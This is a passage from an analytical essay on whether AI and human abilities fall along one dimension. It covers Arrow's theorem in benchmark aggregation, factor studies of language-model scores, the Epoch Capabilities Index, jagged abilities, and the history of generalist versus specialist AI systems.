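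A single weakness is also enough to end dominance. Suppose a fourth test is added, on which C scores 20 and the others score 40. C no longer dominates, but it still ranks first unless the new test counts almost three times as much as each of the others. Most comparisons people make with confidence are probably like this. When Bostrom wrote that the best AI of 2014 was far below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", his claim required the reasonable metrics to agree, but it didn't require one of them to be the correct metric.

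In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell also points out that a machine could surpass us in every dimension of intelligence, but he argues that Kelly is wrong even if no machine does. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people for some tasks, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Russell says that chimpanzees would still depend on us for their survival.

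The evidence about chimpanzee memory comes largely from an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and white squares then covered them. Chimpanzees and university students had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu succeeded in about 80 percent of trials, and the students in about 40 percent.

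But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice at the task, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. The comparison with the students is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. Russell could use another example, such as the bat's use of echoes, without affecting his argument. His argument shows that one mind can have a decisive practical advantage over another without being better at everything, though Vinding pointed out that hands, speech and culture contributed to humans' advantage over other animals.

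### Combining many tests

When AI researchers rank models on a benchmark, a standard set of tests, they have to decide how much each test counts. They often average the scores, but ten points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard to gain on another. To avoid comparing points across tests, some benchmark designers use only the order in which each test ranks the models.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that this method has a limit of its own. They treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates, and apply a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. One might want a method of combining rankings to meet four conditions:

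- It works whatever rankings the tests produce.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on which other models take part.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all four when there are at least three candidates.

In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tests rank models X, Y and Z. Four tests give the order X, Y, Z; three give Y, Z, X; and two give Z, X, Y. The benchmark counts how often each model beats another. X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7.

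When a fourth model, W, is added, the ranking is X, Y, W, Z on the four tests; Y, W, Z, X on the three; and Z, X, Y, W on the two. Every test still has X, Y and Z in the same order relative to each other. But W loses to Y on all nine tests and to X on only six, so adding W moves Y ahead of X, by 19 wins to 16 (the paper mistakenly prints 17 for X).

Comparing two models at a time and ranking the winner of the majority of tests higher would keep W from affecting the order of X and Y, but it would not give a consistent ranking. X beats Y on six tests, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

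In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such circles in real results. They compared three older language models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They searched through combinations of models and measures and found circles in 51 of 57 subjects.

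They also found that circles are usually avoidable. Arrow's theorem requires a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but real rankings tend to have some structure. For example, suppose the models can be lined up from small to large so that each measure ranks some size highest and ranks models lower the further they are from that size in either direction. Majority voting then always produces a consistent order if the number of measures is odd. Across nearly 200,000 small comparisons, majority voting produced a consistent order 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for random rankings.

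The result depended heavily on what the researchers measured. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, which is unsurprising because they measured almost the same thing. One measure of accuracy and two of efficiency gave a consistent ranking 81 percent of the time. On OpenML, a separate collection of data sets, only 40 of 80 data sets produced a consistent ranking, though one model still beat all the others on another 21. Speed and brevity are not obviously parts of intelligence, so some of these circles may be more useful for choosing a product than for judging which model is more intelligent.

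Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested those by experiment. On average, replacing half the correct answers on a test with random ones halves the gaps between the models' scores but keeps the models in the same order. When scores are averaged over many tests, this has the same effect as halving that test's weight. The researchers then searched for the combination of such changes that would change the overall ranking most.

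The more a benchmark's tests differed in how they ranked the models, the easier it was to change the overall ranking. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tests, a model moved by a third of the length of the list in the worst case. On OpenLLM, whose six tests ranged from common sense to mathematics, a model moved by 86 percent of the length. These cases are deliberately extreme, since some tests could lose almost all their influence. But they show why a broad benchmark is harder to summarize than a narrow one, unless models that do well on some of its tests also tend to do well on the rest.

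## Do the scores of AI systems fall along one dimension?

AI models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others. To measure how strong this tendency is, researchers have borrowed methods from mental testing. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, calculate the correlations between benchmarks, and extract a common factor, as psychologists do to find *g* in human test scores.

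In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but three factors, roughly reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the scores better than one. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, as Krakauer reports. They called it "artificial general achievement" because it seemed to reflect what models had learned, and they found little sign of a separate ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single general factor among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

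According to the later studies' figures, a single factor accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores between language models as *g* does between people, which is 40 to 60 percent.

### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because the early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and companies stopped reporting scores on the older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Among these 19 models, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

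Part of that figure arises because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, reading and high-jump scores would correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, because older children do better at both. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date, subtracted that trend, and analysed what was left. The first component still accounted for 77 percent, so a model that was good for its date on one test tended to be good for its date on the others.

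He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis for each, using four benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond).

| Period | Models | Share of variance in first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the share peaked when every company was taking the same approach of training bigger networks on more text. He attributes the later fall to specialization. Some companies began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and others concentrated on programming or tool use.

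The 64 percent figure comes from only four models, too few to show anything. With four models, three components always account for all the variance, so the first explains at least a third even if the scores are random. To see what chance could produce, Krakauer repeatedly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the preceding period. The first component still reached 64 percent in about one shuffle in twenty, and it would do so more often with four models. He accepts that the last period is too small to test. In the analyses he could test, no second factor was stronger than chance would explain. When he added the models one at a time in order of release, without dividing them into periods, the first component stayed above 90 percent.

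The earlier fall is better supported. On all five benchmarks, the share dropped from 92 to 77 percent between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer interprets this as real divergence between models, but the tests may have become too easy. He points out that a benchmark stops separating the best models once they score above 90 percent. If they all score between 93 and 96, the remaining differences are mostly due to luck and mistakes in the questions, and the correlations will fall even if the models haven't specialized. Employers have the same problem when they study a test using only the people they hired for high scores on it.

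Krakauer also looked for trade-offs by removing the common factor from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the calculation produces roughly that average whatever the models are like. The five tests have almost equal weights, so removing the common factor is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The five remainders then add up to about zero, so if one is high, the others must be low on average. With five tests, the correlations between them average about −0.25.

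Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This pattern suggests that solving very hard problems and carrying out routine steps reliably are partly separate skills, though with only 19 models the evidence is modest.

He emphasizes what he calls a "great rotation", a change in how much each test counts towards the common factor. The biggest change came when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was added to the data. The factor's direction turned by 6.4 degrees, where 0 means no change and 90 means an unrelated factor. "Rotation" is a strong word for this, because the old and new sets of weights still matched almost perfectly.

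### One general factor and several special ones

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, directly compared several possible structures. It covered more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The data included each model's answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, so the researchers could check which answers were correlated.

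The researchers tried a structure with a single ability behind all the answers, one with six unrelated abilities (one for each benchmark), and one that combined a general ability with an extra ability for each benchmark. They fitted each structure to random samples of questions and used it to predict answers they had held back. Given one right and one wrong answer, the combined structure gave the right one the higher probability about 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the single ability. The six unrelated abilities predicted individual answers just as well as the combined structure but accounted worst for the correlations.

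Hardy and colleagues therefore preferred the combined structure, which has both general and narrower parts, like Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. A single dimension describes most of what these benchmarks have in common, but not all the differences between models.

Some of the narrower abilities may even conflict. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the ability specific to an instruction-following test, but tended to do worse on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions may slightly impair looser kinds of reasoning. They didn't run an experiment, though, and the decline in story reasoning varied much more between samples than the improvement in following instructions.

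Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for who had submitted them and how they had been tuned. This ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90 percent of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 10 percent, but only one model stayed in the top 1 percent. A single number can therefore separate strong models from weak ones without reliably identifying the best.

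In *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), AI models' scores on creative tasks fell largely along one dimension, even though a person who writes good jokes may be bad at designing experiments. The study gave 83 models 67 sets of creative tasks and averaged the results into six domains, including humour, stories and science. One factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance. It correlated at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge and at 0.55 with a test of reasoning about unfamiliar alphabets, so it was related to those abilities but not identical to them. On five tasks that people also took, creativity was more general among the models than among the people.

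The figure of 81.5 percent is partly due to the averaging. If 66 data sets all correlated with one another at 0.4, their first component would account for 41 percent of the variance. Averaging them in six groups of 11 would largely cancel out the quirks of individual data sets, so the averages would correlate at 0.88 and their first component would account for 90 percent, even though the models were the same. Comparing percentages between studies, or between models and people, is therefore risky unless the tests are of similar breadth.

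Models can still specialize even when their scores share a strong common factor. In the same study, Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but was not among the top five in any other domain, and no model led in all six domains.

### What makes the scores go together?

The general factor may reflect the size of the models. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and models with more of them usually perform better. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, while most of the narrower abilities barely did. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects size. When he accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The narrower abilities that remained helped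 him predict scores on new tests better than existing methods based on size did.

If Kearns is right, the size of a model is a single measurable cause that affects many of its abilities at once, the kind of cause psychologists have long sought for *g*. But size is not itself an ability, and we can't tell from a model's size how it works. A bigger network may do better at many tasks because it has room for better general procedures, for more specialized ones, or for both.

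Training data could have a similar effect. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a company that gathers more or better text is likely to improve its model on many subjects together. In Thomson's terms, the tests would then correlate because they draw on many of the same elements. Krakauer also suggests that a mechanism common to all the models, such as the transformer design, might cause the correlations. That can't be the whole explanation, because a feature every model has can't explain why some models score higher than others.

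Companies also know which benchmarks their customers will look at. A company that works hard on all the famous tests will produce models that do well on all of them, so the scores will correlate even if the models improve at nothing else. Sometimes the test questions end up in the training data. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 but much worse on later ones.

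The models are also not independent of one another, because many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few originals. A sample of 4,000 models is therefore a little like a sample of 4,000 people from a few large families. Hardy and colleagues found that the submitter's identity accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 4 percent for the model's basic design.

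Most of these benchmarks pose questions in text and have answers that a computer can mark, so they leave out much of what people use intelligence for. Even among these benchmarks, correlations can be weak. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between programming and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, though few models had scores on both. The common factor is good evidence that models differ in overall strength on the tasks that AI companies care about and can easily measure, but much weaker evidence about tasks without benchmarks.

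### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale for AI models, the now widely used Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average would not work, because few models have been tested on every benchmark, and a test that was hard in 2023 may be trivial now.

Epoch solves this by linking tests through models that took more than one of them. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and models B and C both took a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but Epoch can compare each with B. With enough links, it can estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test on one scale. Exam boards use similar methods to compare pupils who sat different papers.

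An S-shaped curve for each benchmark connects ability with the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* determines how steeply scores rise with ability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 50 percent, a model at 150 should score 73 percent, and a model at 160 should score 88 percent.

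In September 2026, Epoch AI's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 167. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. These estimates are uncertain by a few points. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a likely range of about 152 to 158.

Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number", which becomes meaningful when readers look up the scores that go with it. In its *Interpreting ECI*, for instance, GPT-5 mini has a value of about 142. It scored 78 percent on a mock American school mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

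The index doesn't prove that ability has one dimension, because its method assumes this. The curves come from item response theory, a family of models for analysing tests. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that these models assume the trait lies on a continuum and estimate each person's position on it. The calculation would give every AI system a number even if the system's abilities were completely unrelated to one another, although the curves would then fit the scores badly.

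The scale also does not show how many times more able one model is than another. Stanford AIMS Lab warns against assuming that a model with an ability of 1.8 is twice as able as one with 0.9. On Epoch's scale, adding 100 to every model's ability and every test's difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so it makes no sense to call Astra 11 percent more capable than GPT-5.

Differences between scores are also less meaningful than they look. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. Epoch could stretch the upper part of its scale and reshape the curves to match without changing its predictions or the order of the models. Epoch found that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did over the two years before, but a different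 scale could show a different acceleration, or none.

One number also leaves out how models of similar overall ability differ. Epoch AI itself publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and it has found a second pattern in the scores, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Rival indices have the same limit. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, but the tie doesn't mean the two models are good at the same things.

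A single scale works least well when it includes people as well as AI systems. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch's data and notes that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models. No single difficulty rating can be right for such a test. The analysis therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one.

### Jagged ability

Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Mitchell applies the term to systems that do very well on some problems but fail surprisingly on similar ones. In 2025, for example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. Mitchell writes that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this isn't true of AI.

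Her view is compatible with the factor studies, which found that a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on others very well. Scores can share a strong common factor even when each model's abilities are extremely uneven. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on a mathematics test and 2, 4 and 6 on a board game that most people can learn in an afternoon. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the variance, but every model is very good at mathematics and very bad at the game. Factor analysis measures only how the models differ from one another, so it can't detect a weakness that they all share.

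The common factor therefore supports ranking models against each other. To learn whether people belong in the same ranking, researchers have to give people and models the same tasks.

Haznitrama and colleagues did this on a small scale with ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes only as pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one picture version and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information.

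The same study gave people and models puzzles that asked for the missing item in a pattern. People solved about 81 percent of the puzzles made of pictures, according to earlier research, but only about 44 percent of a version made of letters and symbols. The models did better with the symbols than with the pictures. A single scale can't account for this difference in the order of difficulty. The human samples were very small, and the two versions used different puzzles, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

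Newer models are also uneven, but their weak areas change over time. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about half of 1 percent on it. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the company's own figures for the model it describes, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

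Other weaknesses have lasted longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it, a kind of learning that most benchmarks don't test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scores 74 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, when it can use tools. It scores 41 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of projects that human freelancers have already completed for pay. Percentages on different tests can't be compared directly, and few of those freelancers could answer the academic questions. But someone who knew only the exam result and judged the model as they would a person would probably expect it to complete more of the projects.

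## Do broad AI systems lose to specialized ones?

A language model can score well on every benchmark and still lose on each one to a program designed only for that task. Kelly and LeCun both expect broad systems to lose this way. How much they lose depends on the tasks and the machines, so researchers have to measure it.

### The General Problem Solver

In August 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved its first theorem. Its methods and knowledge applied only to logic. The three then wanted one program for many kinds of problem, and began work on the General Problem Solver in 1957. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* followed in December 1958.

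Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, explain the program's main method, means-ends analysis, with the example of someone in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The program compares the present situation with the goal and finds a difference of more than 2,000 miles. It then picks the action from its list that best reduces the difference, which is a flight. The traveller has no ticket and isn't at the airport, so the program treats each obstacle as a new problem and applies the same procedure to it. When nothing blocks an action, the program carries it out and compares the new situation with the goal. The procedure works equally well on logic, with formulas in place of locations and rules of inference in place of journeys.

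The General Problem Solver solved a variety of problems this way, but a person had to set each one up, deciding that location, tickets and money mattered and that the colour of the suitcase didn't. Laird and Rosenbloom regard this choice as a key part of solving any problem, and the program never made it. The program also tended to pursue one subproblem after another into what Newell described as a deeper and deeper hole, because its subroutines had no information about the wider task.

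Newell and Simon also found that people didn't always work from differences. In one puzzle, each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. A person who is told that D is 5 concludes that T is 0, because 5 + 5 = 10. Newell and Simon began to write small pieces of knowledge like this, which apply whenever the situation fits, as if-then rules. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell*, Newell increasingly concentrated on overcoming the inflexibility of the early programs, and worked towards a general theory of the mind for the rest of his life.

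Newell's rules also helped researchers who had given up on general methods. Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan heard him lecture about them at Stanford in 1967 and used the idea in a program for chemists.

### Knowledge instead of method

DENDRAL was a program that worked out the structure of unknown molecules. Its main evidence was a mass spectrum, a record of the fragments produced when an electron beam breaks up a sample. DENDRAL's general method was to list every chemically plausible structure, predict the spectrum of each and keep the best match. But the list could be enormous. An amine (a compound containing nitrogen) with 20 carbon atoms has about 14.7 million possible structures.

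In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg describe how they added rules for particular families of molecules. For one amine, the rules reduced 14.7 million possible structures to about 1.3 million using the mass spectrum alone. When the rules also used data from a second instrument, which counted certain groups of atoms, only the correct structure remained. The researchers estimated that the specialized methods could be up to 30,000 times faster than the general ones, which is the difference between half a second and more than four hours.

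They quoted Newell himself, who had written that the more general a method is, the less powerful it is. Each extra condition in a problem, he explained, is "one more item that can be exploited in finding the solution." Because of this tradeoff, DENDRAL was an expert on some families of molecule but, by its makers' account, a novice or worse on most of chemistry.

Researchers built many such "expert systems" in the following years. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Feigenbaum's colleagues drew its 55 if-then rules from one specialist in less than 50 hours of interviews. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the researchers defined agreement. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from specialist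 knowledge and "only very secondarily" from its method of inference.

PUFF's method of inference, though, came from MYCIN, a program about infectious diseases. The engineers replaced the rules about infections with rules about lungs, so one general procedure served two specialties, much as in Samuels's Library Model of the mind. PUFF is good evidence that reasoning without knowledge is weak, but not evidence against a generalist that has the knowledge.

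Expert systems stayed narrow because adding knowledge to them took so much labour. Feigenbaum found that experts couldn't state much of what they knew, so an engineer had to extract it case by case, and 55 rules about lungs didn't help with kidneys. Language models acquire knowledge from text without interviews, so adding another subject takes far less work.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He argues that general methods that use computing power eventually win by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so methods that build in human knowledge get ahead. Over a slightly longer period it grows enormously, and general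 methods that can use it overtake them.

If the price of computing halves every two years, a method that was 30,000 times too slow in 1970 would be fast enough by about 2000. But DENDRAL's exhaustive search would gain little from that speedup. Each extra carbon atom multiplies the number of possible amines by about 2.6, so a computer 30,000 times faster could handle molecules with only about eleven more carbon atoms. Sutton's case is stronger for methods that learn where to search.

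AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. They gave it the rules of each game but no human advice on how to play, and it beat a leading program at all three. Its chess opponent, Stockfish, judged positions using rules that people had refined over many years.

But the researchers trained a separate network for each game, so their general method produced three specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues use this kind of distinction to reconcile their view with Sutton's. They accept his lesson about knowledge of a domain but think it doesn't apply to concentrating on one domain. As computers improve, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

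### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case on mathematics, biology and other people's work rather than new experiments. They start from the premise that resources are limited. Besides the argument about dividing energy between tasks, they point out that a generalist animal may have traits suited to several habitats but never the ideal combination for any of them. They add that competition eliminates firms that fall below the standard in their market, and they expect customers to abandon AI systems that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the domain that matters to them. The argument is plausible, but rats and crows have done well as generalists, and general-purpose chips outsell most specialized ones despite wasting energy.

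They also cite results showing that planning can be intractable in the worst case. A specialized agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations and goals it considers. A broad agent could do the same if it could tell which kind of problem it faced, but the General Problem Solver left that judgment to people.

Their most direct evidence is interference between tasks, which researchers call negative transfer. Imagine a network with one adjustable number. It does the first task best when the number is 2 and the second when it is 6, and its error on each task is the square of the distance from the best value. Training on both tasks equally will settle on 4, with an error of 4 on each. Two separate networks, one for each task, would have no error. If both tasks required a 2, sharing a network would add no error, and examples of one task would help the network learn the other.

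Dhar and colleagues emphasize the benefit of learning tasks together. They present a theorem that puts an upper limit on the gap between a model's errors in training and its errors on new cases. If the tasks are related, learning *n* of them together divides that limit by about √*n*, so with 16 tasks it falls to a quarter. The actual improvement may be smaller, because the theorem only limits how large the gap can be. Neither result shows whether chemistry and law are more like the tasks that conflict or the tasks that help each other.

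If the network in the example had a second adjustable number and could tell the tasks apart, it could use 2 for one task and 6 for the other. Interference should therefore be worst in networks that are small for the range of work they do.

Some large language models work a little like this, with many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each word or part of a word. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this design an admission that uniform sharing fails, and say that these models do best through "internal specialization." That may describe the parts correctly, but the whole model comes from one training run and answers questions on any subject. The experts also need not correspond to subjects. In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues examined a model called Mixtral and found no obvious pattern connecting its experts with topics such as biology and philosophy.

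### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They object to checklists of abilities because nobody could finish testing an unlimited number of possible skills.

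They argue that a system needs generic knowledge to learn quickly, and that it can get this knowledge by finding patterns in unlabelled data. It also needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions, so it can plan. They expect the best systems to combine several kinds of model, and doubt that programs that only predict the next word will be enough, because small errors build up over a long sequence.

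Many people would use the term "general intelligence" for a system that could learn to do any human job better than a human. Goldfeder and colleagues' goal is broader than most definitions of AGI, since it includes useful work beyond human ability. They say their definition is closest to one by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. They differ from him mainly in that they refuse to call this "general" and don't want to use people as the benchmark. So they share much of their opponents' goal, but they reject the idea that one model should do all the work at once, such as both predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

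Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, like other single scales, depends on how much each task counts, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. A system may also learn a skill such as welding quickly because it has already read a thousand welding manuals. Unlike a plain measure of speed, Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience.

### Contests between general and specialized systems

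*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a report by OpenAI, compares general and specialized systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. It covers three of the company's systems: o1, a general reasoning model; o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further on programming and equipped for this contest; and o3, a later general model.

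For the contest, o1-ioi split each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty random choices from the same programs would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the same limit on submissions. Without splitting up the problems or grouping the programs, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In training, o3 had learned on its own to check its work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

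On the programming site CodeForces, OpenAI could also compare o1 with its own specialized version.

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1, general | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, after extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with its full contest strategy | 2214 |
| o3, general | 2724 |

Specializing o1 to produce o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points, which shows that concentrating on one domain helps when the starting model is the same. The next general model, o3, beat o1-ioi by 510 points. That doesn't show that generality helps, because o3 was newer and its training used much more computing. OpenAI did not report results for a version of o3 specialized in the same way.

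Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) later showed that specialized strategies can still be useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, they used gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their system generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits them in rotation, much as o1-ioi did. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest, a first for an open-weight model. An organization that can't train a bigger model can make up some of the difference with a design suited to the task.

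Mathematics went through a similar change. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems solved four of the six and finished one point short of gold. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. This version was not purely general, since DeepMind had given it extra training and some advice on olympiad problems. General models have improved since then. If GPT-6 Astra's reported 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is accurate, a specialized system could beat it by at most two percentage points on that test.

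Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2023 that the general model GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent on a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5 percent. GPT-4 needed carefully designed prompts to reach its score, and the two systems came from different underlying models. Exam scores also don't establish how well either system would perform in a clinic. Still, the result suggests that a medical model doesn't always outperform a general one on medical questions.

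### Chess and proteins

Specialists have kept their lead longest in chess. The chess engine Stockfish, which adopted a small neural network in 2020, now plays far above the level of any human champion. In August 2025, Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models. o3 won, beating Grok 4 in a final where Grok repeatedly gave away its queen. Although o3 could earn a gold medal in programming, it was a modest chess player. Newer models may play better, but the gap between o3 and Stockfish was very large.

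A chess program examines millions of positions a second, doing only a little calculation for each. A language model does far more calculation to produce a single word, so it is badly suited to this kind of search, just as a general-purpose chip is to compressing video.

Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind designed both the network and its training for this one problem, and AlphaFold was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match it, unless part of that system specialized in proteins. AlphaFold and similar programs remain the standard tools for predicting protein shapes.

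However, AlphaFold's later history also favours some breadth. In 2024 Josh Abramson and colleagues published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. They reported that it beat many tools designed for only one of these combinations. Learning one task presumably helped with the others, because the same chemistry governs them all. AlphaFold 3 is narrower than a chatbot but broader than the tools it beat, so "specialists win" is too vague to explain its success. How broad a system should be seems to depend on how much its tasks have in common.

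### One intelligence or a toolbox?

A chatbot that plays chess badly can call the chess engine Stockfish and then play better than any human. Researchers were already asking in 1971 whether a system like this is one broad intelligence or a set of tools. Feigenbaum and colleagues discussed what researchers then called the "big switch" hypothesis, that a general problem solver is simply a row of specialists with a switch to choose between them.

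The switch has to choose which specialist to use. DENDRAL had a specialist for each of several families of molecule, and it had to guess the family unless a person specified it. If the chosen specialist found nothing that fitted the data, the program tried another. When no specialist was suitable, the switch moved to a default position and the program used the slow general methods. Feigenbaum and colleagues thought this default might be the most important position, since it let the program attempt problems that nobody had prepared it for.

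They also wrote a program that derived specialized rules for families of molecules, such as alcohols and ethers, from the general theory of how molecules break up. DENDRAL then used these rules. The program covered only a tiny range of simple molecules without rings or double bonds, but it did a job that people had been doing by hand.

Whether a specialist is worth making depends on how often its problem comes up. Suppose a general method needs four hours for each problem, while a specialist needs almost no time but takes 400 hours to build. Building the specialist saves time if there are more than about 100 problems to solve. A broad system that could build specialists would save time by using its general methods on rare problems and building tools for common ones, as people do.

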